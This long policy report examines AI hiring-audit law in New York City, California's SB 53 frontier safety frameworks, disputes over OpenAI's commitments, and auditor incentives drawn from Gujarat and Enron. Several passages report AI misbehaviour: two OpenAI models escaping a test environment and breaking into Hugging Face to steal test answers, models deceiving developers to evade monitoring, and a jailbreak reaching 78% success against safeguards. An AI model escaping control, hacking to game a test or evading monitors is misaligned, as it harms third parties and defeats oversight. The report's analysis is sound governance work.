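An employer that hides a bad audit may be acting rationally. The city does not punish a low ratio, but a rejected applicant could use it as evidence in a discrimination suit, which may cost the employer far more than the city's fine for not publishing. New York State strengthened this motive in December 2025, when it wrote into its human rights law that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, whatever the employer intended. So the employers with the worst results have the most to gain from not publishing, and the published audits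 probably make hiring software look fairer than it is. Wright and colleagues could not prove that employers had hidden bad audits. They knew of only one report that had disappeared from an employer's site. It showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, but the employer may have stopped using the tool.

### Inside the published audits

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every published audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each for a particular tool and type of job. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit.

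At least one ratio fell below 0.8 in 53% of the audits, a worse result than the earlier study suggests. Both findings can be true, because an audit reports many ratios and a single low one puts it in the 53%. Still, many employers and software companies published figures that might interest a plaintiff's lawyer, so fear of lawsuits cannot have stopped every firm from publishing.

A more basic problem is that many applicants decline to state their race or sex. The auditor then leaves them out of the ratios and reports only their number. In 83% of the audits, some applicants were left out for this reason, and in several they far outnumbered the applicants whose details the auditor had.

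To see how much this matters, add 50 applicants of unknown sex to the earlier example, in which 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men advanced. Gerchick and colleagues calculate the extremes by assuming that all the missing people belong to one group:

lowest possible rate = selected / (applied + missing) = 40 / 150 = 0.27

highest possible rate = (selected + missing) / (applied + missing) = 90 / 150 = 0.6

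Dividing by the men's rate of 0.5 gives an impact ratio between 0.53 and 1.2, so women could be at a serious disadvantage or an advantage even though the published ratio is 0.8. Under this worst-case assumption, 70% of the ratios in audits that disclosed the number of missing applicants could be below 0.8.

Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. If the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the share that could be below 0.8 would fall to 28%. Both percentages describe what the data cannot rule out, not how many tools are estimated to be biased. An auditor could narrow the range by reporting how many of the missing applicants advanced, but the law does not require it.

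An auditor may also combine records from many employers that use the same tool. This helps when one employer has too few applicants for reliable statistics, but it can hide a problem at a single employer. Suppose one employer advances 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.5. If an auditor combines its records with those of other employers that together advanced 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women, the ratio for the pool is 0.95, and the first employer can post that figure as its own audit result. Readers often could not tell how much of an employer's own data its audit contained, and some audits may have contained none. Reports posted by JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies appear to share results from the same analyses, which the law may well allow.

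The rules permit test data when there are too few real records, and 16% of the reports used it. One auditor gave imaginary applicants scores from a random number generator. In another case, the test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group. Neither result shows how the tool treats real applicants. The rules also allow auditors to omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This is statistically sensible, since a ratio based on three people means little, but it often removes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants from the figures.

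Some of these audits broke the rules, but many of the worst weaknesses were legal. Stricter enforcement would not have stopped an employer from relying on pooled data or leaving out applicants of unknown race.

### One problem or seventeen

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law over its first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review judged enforcement "ineffective". The city's department had looked at the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

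Timko and Schmidt, who work for DCI Consulting, a firm that sells these audits, give a fuller account in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. Nobody has confirmed them, and the department declined to investigate them all fully. The department had also largely ignored its own investigation procedures and the city's technology office, which could have supplied expertise.

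The 32 companies came from lists of employers that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, already knew had published audits. Checking those employers could improve what they publish, but it could not catch an employer that used a covered tool and published nothing.

For those cases the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints. It had told the city council that it had not received many and was taking an "education-first approach". The low number is little reassurance, because applicants usually can't recognise a violation. An applicant who receives no notice has no reason to suspect that software played a part. Complaining was also difficult. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

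Wright and colleagues say that the law gives the department no power to start investigations without a complaint, while the Comptroller concluded that the department could. In its reply, the department blamed a shortage of resources rather than a lack of authority, which supports the Comptroller's conclusion. It also said that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to handle complaints better and review audits more closely. But it rejected the two recommendations most relevant to null compliance, which were to study why complaints were so rare and to set up a process for finding violators that nobody had complained about.

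The department has since changed. *Don't Try This In New York City* (November 2026), a review by the law firm WilmerHale, describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission with a reputation for aggressive enforcement. The mayor plans to add 71 posts to a staff of 450. A new research division has 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases, and in autumn 2026 the department warned firms about harmful uses of algorithms, including against workers. Its largest case so far, a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash, was about delivery workers' pay, and there is no sign yet of a comparable case under Local Law 144. The new staff could review audits better, but to find employers that have wrongly exempted themselves, they would have to ask employers one by one how they make decisions.

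### What the law has achieved

The law has had some benefits. It created a market for a new kind of audit, and Gerchick and colleagues found 11 firms supplying such audits. It also made figures on hiring software public when almost none had been before, and researchers have compiled them into a dataset anyone can use. Wright and colleagues, despite their criticisms, think the law's most useful effect may be inside companies, where it makes employers measure what their tools do and ask whether they need them.

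New York's law also gave other legislators an example to learn from. Both research teams recommend a central register, and Gerchick and colleagues would also require employers to file an audit before they start using a tool. In Illinois, it has been a civil rights violation since January 2026 to use AI in employment decisions if the effect is discriminatory, whether or not anyone has audited the tool, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). New York's law sets no such limit, though it is unclear whether New York's experience influenced Illinois.

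Nobody knows whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination. The published audits are not enough to tell, because employers choose whether to publish and can combine their data with data from others. Gerchick and colleagues also saw employers replace the previous year's audit with the new one, which removes the results needed for a comparison over time. Even a clear fall in the use of biased software would not show that discrimination had fallen. The employer that switched off its tools in New York presumably has people doing that work now, and the law does not require anyone to measure their bias.

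The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* directs officials to study how hiring algorithms affect the hiring and work of the city's own employees. The study will not fill the gap, because it does not cover private employers.

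## Firms held to safety plans they write themselves

New York's law lets employers judge whether it covers them. California's SB 53 gives AI developers less room to do so, because coverage depends on compute and revenue, but it lets them write most of the rules they must follow. Each large developer publishes its own safety plan, and the state can penalize it for departing from that plan. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described SB 53 as the first state law aimed at potentially catastrophic risks from advanced AI.

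### What SB 53 requires

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an online copy of the statute, lists ten topics that a large developer must cover in its frontier safety framework. They include how it decides that a model could cause a catastrophe, what precautions it then takes, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages models that only its own staff use. The statute defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The developer must publish the framework and comply with it.

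The statute sets no minimum for what developers must promise in their frameworks. As the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted, developers only have to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage these risks. A developer that rarely uses outside assessors could apparently comply by writing that it uses them when it sees fit. Developers can also rewrite their frameworks whenever they like, if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

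A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. It also regularly sends the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks or its compliance, though the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most reportable incidents involve actual harm, such as a death after someone steals a model. The exception is when a model, outside a test meant to provoke such behavior, deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. A model that broke into another company's computers without injuring anyone might therefore not be reportable.

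No official routinely checks whether developers follow their plans. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. An earlier version of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement to satisfy opponents.

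### The price of a precise promise

A law that punishes developers for breaking their safety commitments, without specifying what they must commit to, gives them a reason to commit to less. As an example with invented figures, suppose a developer is deciding whether to commit to four weeks of outside testing before every release. The commitment would earn it goodwill worth $2 million. There is a one-in-five chance that a rival's launch will make a release urgent, in which case waiting for the tests would cost $20 million. Breaking the commitment would cost $5 million in bad publicity, plus any fines and legal fees resulting from the law.

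| Legal cost of breaking the promise | What the developer does in a hurry | Expected cost of promising | Net gain from promising |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Breaks it and loses $5m | 0.2 × 5 = $1m | 2 − 1 = $1m |
| $10m | Breaks it and loses $15m | 0.2 × 15 = $3m | 2 − 3 = −$1m |
| $25m | Keeps it and loses $20m | 0.2 × 20 = $4m | 2 − 4 = −$2m |

Without a law, the developer makes the promise and sometimes breaks it. Under either legal penalty, it does better to write only that it will test "as appropriate", because that wording costs nothing and nobody can prove the developer violated it. The heavier penalty would make the original promise reliable if the developer still made it.

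A legislature can avoid this problem by writing the four weeks of testing into law. The problem also disappears if a precise promise earns the developer goodwill worth more than $4 million, because the developer would then make the promise and keep it even under the heaviest penalty. SB 53's fines are at most $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of this size, so they may do little either to make developers keep their promises or to make them write vaguer ones.

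In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI published a safety framework that barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK, Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. A week later, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and said the limit did not apply to a model made for coding. The precise limit was awkward for xAI because critics could compare the model's score with it, which they could not have done with a promise to keep models "acceptably honest".

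### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. It concerned OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, and commits the company to safeguards at each.

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. In the model's safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI said it was treating a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time. GPT-5.3-Codex had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests. In one, a set of simulated networks, it completed 80% of the scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor. OpenAI was not sure the model could do what the company's definition of High describes, such as automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target, but could not rule this out.

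OpenAI had built safeguards against customers who might misuse the model, including monitoring and identity checks. The dispute was about the danger that the model itself might deceive people or sabotage research while OpenAI's staff used it. The framework seemed to require safeguards against this danger for any model rated High in cybersecurity that OpenAI used widely inside the company. OpenAI monitored internal use, but not in real time, and conceded that this monitoring would not be adequate for the formal report its framework calls for.

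The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own commitments and therefore the law. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, Nolan (2026) reported on February 10 in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. In the safety report, OpenAI had already explained that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that combined High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and it believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy.

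OpenAI had no robust test or threshold for long-range autonomy. It relied on indirect tests, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks, and on its own experts' judgement. The year before, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* had listed long-range autonomy among the research topics that did not yet qualify for formal tracking. So on OpenAI's reading, whether a required safeguard applied depended on an ability that the company did not formally track.

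The safety report contains evidence for both sides. The model solved none of the long, multi-stage attack scenarios it was given by Irregular, an outside security company. But OpenAI wrote that the model's hacking results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and government testers saw it make new findings after tens of hours of work. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

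OpenAI's reading makes some sense, because a model that can hack but soon loses track of its task is less likely to escape or carry out sabotage. However, OpenAI published that reading in the same document that announced the High rating. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, a group that sponsored SB 53, said the original wording did not look ambiguous to him. A company that interprets its own rule when it is releasing a model knows which interpretation will allow the release. OpenAI might not even have needed to argue that the rule was ambiguous, because the statute's wording apparently allowed it to change the rule before the release and publish the change up to 30 days later.

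The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. California did sue OpenAI in November 2026 over an attack its models carried out in July.

In that attack, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. They reportedly worked on their own for days. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the Midas Project's founder, who asked where the safeguards were now that a model had plainly shown long-range autonomy. Critics also argued that the models had reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. This was disputable because part of the definition requires a model to find unknown security flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether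 the flaws used in the attack qualified.

### Scores for twelve frameworks

OpenAI's framework is more detailed than most. In December 2025, the nonprofit SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), which scores the frameworks of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention and 100% if its treatment is exemplary. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a commitment such as "we will".

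Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and the Canadian developer Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The table also shows what a company would score if it copied the best existing commitment on every criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Deciding how much risk is acceptable, and measuring it | 17% | 39% |
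| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Assigning responsibility and oversight | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Nine companies scored zero on looking for risks that nobody had yet identified. No company scored as high as 25% for defining how much risk it would accept in terms an outsider could check, since most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable". Commitments on keeping control of a model that acts against its developer were weaker still, with a median score of 6%. Seven companies did not mention internal audit, and none promised to let outside evaluators publish without interference.

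Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the low totals partly reflect a demanding standard. The scores also measure what companies wrote, so a careless company with a good drafter can outscore a careful one that writes little. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five leading developers scored best. Those companies may have better ideas, but Stelling and colleagues suggest that ambitious promises may also be easier to publish when a company is under less pressure to carry them out. This fits the example of the hurried developer.

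### Before and after January 2026

If SB 53 discourages precise promises, frameworks should have become vaguer around the time it took effect. The clearest sign of this is that two leading developers now have one document for the law and another for their own policy.

Anthropic had followed a voluntary plan, the Responsible Scaling Policy, since 2023. In December 2025, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and said that much of it reflected practices it had followed for years. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, says the new document is significantly thinner than the voluntary policy and sets tiers of risk without binding precautions for them. Stelling and colleagues had no complaint against Anthropic, but they also chose to score the voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive.

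OpenAI did something similar in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it named as its framework under SB 53 and designed to meet "baseline legal requirements". It kept the Preparedness Framework for its own policy, including practices that go further than the law. The top tier for hacking in the legal document describes nearly the same abilities as the Preparedness Framework's Critical level, but the document's safety measures do not include the promise to halt development at that level. Instead, release and further development depend on whether the remaining risk is "within acceptable levels", and OpenAI decides what is acceptable.

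The more demanding promises are now in documents that neither company has designated as its legal framework. The state could still act against misleading statements about these promises, because the ban on such statements covers anything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk. The state would have more trouble punishing a company that openly dropped a promise.

Other retreats are harder to blame on SB 53. In September 2025, before the governor signed the bill, Google DeepMind removed a numerical benchmark from its definition of dangerous AI research ability. The old version referred to doubling the rate of progress seen in 2020–2024, and the new one refers only to "substantially accelerating" it. A month earlier, xAI had changed "would" to "may" in several commitments. Neither company gave a clear reason.

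The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger limits. Some cited what competitors were doing. Anthropic removed its pledge in February 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had been pushing for the change for about a year, since well before SB 53 passed. He said the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to them would have forced Anthropic to slow down while rivals kept going. He did not think Anthropic had given in to that pressure. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concluded that honesty about such constraints was better, on balance, than promises the company would not keep, though it warned that others might use the change as an excuse.

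In 2025, OpenAI moved persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework, but its legal compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework, covers "harmful manipulation". OpenAI describes its approach to that risk as exploratory. California's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention manipulation, so OpenAI probably added it because the document is also meant to meet the European code of practice.

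On this evidence, developers seem to put less in a document when the law enforces it. But commitments were already weakening without any legal threat, and competition explains much of that.

### Industry influence on the standards

Developers also influence what the law requires before they write plans under it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI bills up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills had failed while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. SB 53 fits that pattern. Its preamble says that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry practice, and the law requires developers to describe how they follow "industry-consensus best practices". Companies that set those practices therefore help set the standard for their own plans.

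Legislators weakened the bill further during negotiations. Besides dropping the audits, they limited the reporting of several kinds of incident to cases that cause harm, added the good-faith exemption, and made risk assessments of internally used models confidential. Industry associations led the opposition, but Anthropic supported the bill.

A company that has built a filter or a monitoring system can also argue that regulators should accept it in place of a stricter requirement. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework argues that monitoring after release may be a better defence against harmful manipulation than testing before release. That may be correct, since influence campaigns depend on how people use a model, but the argument also favours the measure that does not delay a launch.

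Outsiders need to know whether a company's safeguards work, but the company usually makes that judgement itself. Before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI let the UK's AI Security Institute attack its safeguards. In about ten hours, the institute found a method that got prohibited answers to about 78% of a set of hacking requests, with up to 200 attempts at each. OpenAI published this result and concluded that its safeguards as a whole reduced the risk sufficiently, arguing that it could still detect and ban people who got past them. SB 53 does not require anyone else to decide whether the safeguards were good enough.

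In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal system that would override state rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the proposal described this override in far more detail than the measurement methods, the thresholds or the institutions that would assess models. If Congress enacted the override first, state duties could disappear before working federal ones replaced them.

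California may not have been able to pass a better law. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill the year before, and if the legislature had refused to compromise, it might have ended up with no law at all.

### The case for letting firms write the plan

Firms know their own work better than any official does, so they are better placed to write their safety plans. Coglianese and Lazer saw this advantage in planning rules generally. A statute written in 2025 that named particular tests would already look dated. Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom Gallagher quotes as a critic of prescriptive rules, argues that the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards and that technologists should take the lead.

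SB 53 also requires the large developers it covers to publish safety frameworks, which had been voluntary. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish them, and six never did. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking the law only because OpenAI had to publish a plan and follow it. Publication also makes weak plans easier to spot. Stelling and colleagues found that a company could score three times the median just by copying commitments its competitors had already made, so it would struggle to argue that those commitments were impractical.

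A self-written limit can also change what a company does. In August 2026, OpenAI said that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached its Critical level for hacking, and it paused some internal work on the model. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning and began rewriting the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI acted weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, so public pressure may have mattered as much as the written limit. The International AI Safety Report 2026 found the effect of frameworks uncertain, because few outsiders have assessed whether companies follow them.

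Safety standards can draw on firms' expertise without each firm writing its own. American companies follow accounting rules written by the Financial Accounting Standards Board, an expert nonprofit that a federal regulator oversees. Gallagher suggests this as a model for AI. A developer could not change such a board's rules just before a release.

OpenAI itself has since asked for more prescriptive rules. On August 21, 2026, it called on California to strengthen SB 53, a bill it had lobbied against the year before. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as a model breaking into computer systems, and to meet stronger security requirements throughout development. These duties would cover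 the stage of development at which OpenAI's own models had escaped.

OpenAI may have learned from the attack and wanted every developer to take the precautions it was now taking or, less generously, it may have wanted to raise rivals' costs and repair its reputation. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the new duties could become a "moat" that protects established firms but might also be necessary. In 2025, OpenAI itself had warned the governor that start-ups often could not absorb costs that large firms could.

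A common security requirement would not affect most start-ups unless California also lowered the $500 million revenue threshold for SB 53's heavier duties. It would, however, remove a disadvantage OpenAI had taken on relative to other large developers by accepting what it called "great cost and delays" to improve its security. A company would want its rivals to face the same requirement whether it cared mainly about safety or about market share, so OpenAI's request is weak evidence of its motive.

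## Auditors chosen and paid by the companies they audit

When California's legislators dropped independent audits from SB 53, they left each developer to judge its own safeguards. Outside audits are the usual remedy, but in most industries the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, as employers do for bias audits in New York. An auditor who reports problems may lose that client, and other companies may hear of it and hire someone more lenient. Lenient auditors therefore get more work, even if no company asks for a false report.

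For an auditor who cares only about money, passing a firm that should fail pays off if

V > p × L

An auditor gains financially from a false pass when V > pL, where V is the value of the future fees the auditor would lose by reporting honestly, p is the chance that someone exposes the false pass, and L is what the auditor would then lose in fines and business. Suppose V is $100,000 and L is $2 million. If the chance of exposure is 2%, the expected loss is $40,000, so the auditor gains from the false pass. If the chance is 20%, the expected loss is $400,000, so the auditor does better by reporting honestly. The formula describes only the financial pressure on auditors, which some will resist because most also care about their professional standards.

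A reform can reduce V by taking the choice of auditor away from the firm, or raise p by checking the auditor's work, and an experiment in India did both.

### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports on two years of changes to pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator.

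Gujarat had required private audits since 1996, when its High Court concluded that government inspections were not controlling pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditors, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the regulator. The rules otherwise looked strict. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and had to renew their certificates every two years, no audit firm could serve a plant for more than three years running, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports.

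Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile factory cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants said that a report could be bought for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, then about $200 to $300. At such prices, some auditors cannot have taken all the measurements they reported. The regulator didn't believe the reports and gave them only a cursory review.

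The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. A random draw put 233 under a new system, and the other 240 stayed under the old one.

| | Ordinary system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at a price it negotiated | A central fund, at a fixed 45,000 rupees |
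| Checks on the auditor's readings | Very few | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of them without warning |
| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees an audit |

The colleges measured the same pollutants at the same points in the plant, typically ten days after the auditor. To score an auditor, the researchers subtracted the college's reading from each of the auditor's readings and divided the difference by the standard deviation of the college readings, a measure of how widely they varied. They then averaged the results across pollutants. A score of zero meant a perfect match, and a score of −1 meant the auditor's readings were one standard deviation too low. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

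Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at plants under the ordinary system, where auditors did not expect it. The clearest falsification there was in readings of particulates, the fine dust and soot from boiler chimneys. Auditors reported 7% of plants as over the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% over it. Auditors also put 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where a reading passes without looking suspiciously good. The colleges found only 19% in that band.

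Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the limit was 29 percentage points higher in the auditors' reports than in the colleges' checks. Under the new system, the gap fell by roughly 80%, to about 5 points. Some false reporting continued, with auditors still reporting 39% of particulate readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the checks.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new system. The incentives almost certainly explain this difference, because better auditors can't explain a difference within the same firm.

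About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system were also polluting less than the other plants, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the ordinary system account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11, though they had reason to think those readings were genuine.

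The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because honest audits reduced pollution mainly at the dirtiest plants, which had the most reason to fear a serious penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in fewer than 10% of cases when its own inspectors found pollution below 1.5 times the limit, and in more than 70% when they found pollution above ten times the limit.

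Duflo and colleagues tested random assignment, central payment and repeat readings as a single package, so their study can't separate the effects of each. They added pay for accuracy a year later, and the pollution that auditors reported at the new-system plants then rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others. That suggests the bonus had its own effect, but it started at all the new-system plants at once, so there was no randomised comparison. The researchers also argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor whom nobody checks can take a higher fee without doing more work, and checks achieve less if a plant can still hire an auditor known for leniency.

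They tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 a plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, a figure based mostly on strong assumptions about the harm pollution does. They also warn that the colleges might have begun to collude with the auditors if the trial had lasted longer than two years.

### Enron and the Sarbanes–Oxley Act

Publicly traded companies also hire and pay their financial auditors. Enron, an energy-trading company, hid debts in partnerships it effectively controlled and reported profits it had not earned. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, approved the accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other services, and Andersen would have risked losing both sources of income if it had disputed the accounts.

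Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Andersen's staff had shredded documents about it, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, because the judge had misdirected the jury, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and almost all of its staff. Even the risk of losing the whole firm, which is L in the formula above, had not deterred it. The partners who handled Enron stood to lose their biggest client at once if they challenged it, whereas the loss from exposure was uncertain and would be shared with tens of thousands of colleagues.

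The Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002, created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit body that registers, inspects and disciplines audit firms. The act also stopped auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and moved the choice of auditor from a company's managers to a committee of independent directors. The partner in charge of an audit must hand over to a colleague after five years. Managers must assess the company's internal controls, meaning its safeguards against error and fraud in the accounts, and at larger companies the auditor must check that assessment.

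These changes raised the chance of exposure and removed some of the money at stake, but the company still pays its auditor and can replace it. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock-market regulator, had supported making companies change audit firms regularly, but Congress left out that requirement.

The fullest review of the research, *SOX after Ten Years* by John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan (2014), covered more than 120 papers. It found that financial reporting seemed to have improved, but the evidence that the Act caused this was weak, partly because the Act applied to nearly every listed company at once, leaving few for comparison. Costs were substantial, especially for small companies, but fell over time. In a 2005 survey by Financial Executives International, an association of finance chiefs, large companies put the first-year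 cost of the internal-control rules at about $4.4 million each. In 2010, Congress permanently exempted the smallest listed companies from having an auditor check their internal controls. Coates and Srinivasan found no clear answer on whether the benefits exceeded the costs.

The evidence for the inspections is stronger than for the rest of the Act. Some foreign governments refused to let the American inspectors in, so Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) could compare foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors the board could inspect with those whose auditors it could not. Auditors subject to inspection gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in internal controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. But inspection has not made audits reliable. In 2023, inspectors judged that auditors had gathered too little evidence for their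 opinions in about 46% of the audits examined. Inspectors look for risky audits, so the share across all audits is probably lower.

### The White House Accord's outside auditors

American AI policy has adopted outside auditing without most of these protections. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) promised to audit their safety controls. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the promises fit on a single page. President Trump told reporters that the Accord was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

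The Accord has four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, in areas such as hacking and biological and chemical threats, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
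4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The original text contained no dates. On December 3, 2026, the White House announced that the companies would form the internal team and hire the outside auditor by December 31 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). They are to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by January 31, 2027, and will "aim" for the board committee to meet by the same day. The audits themselves have no deadline (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026), so a company could meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract.

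| Open question | What the Accord provides |
|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | Each company chooses its own |
| Who pays? | It does not say, so presumably the company |
| What does the auditor test? | Whether controls are "operating as intended", by no set method |
| Who sees the report? | The board committee; it requires no publication |
| What follows a failure? | The company should fix the problem, but faces no penalty |

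The Accord's phrase "operating as intended", quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), could let a company pass an audit with inadequate safeguards. If a company expects its filter to stop 60% of dangerous requests and it does, the filter is operating as intended and the company passes, even if 60% is far too low. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which may reduce this problem, but they would be setting the standards for their own audits.

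The lack of a penalty also matters, because Gujarat's plants mostly cleaned up where they had reason to fear one. An AI company whose auditor reports a failure would have to answer to its own directors and might be embarrassed if the report became public.

Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord does not define who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with reviews of very different quality. She wants auditors to disclose their business ties to a company before they start. She also warns about firms that review controls they helped to design, a problem close to that of Andersen's consulting. Tighter entry requirements would probably bring Schellman business, but the gaps she describes are real. Business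 Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord sets no single testing method and creates no common government-appointed auditor.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further than the Accord's text requires by letting outside researchers work inside the companies. Anthropic announced on October 15, 2026, that six staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluation group, had company computers, desks and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. A month later OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It said the agreements also supported its commitments under the Accord.

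Apollo has published the most detail about its terms at OpenAI, which makes them the easiest to set beside METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
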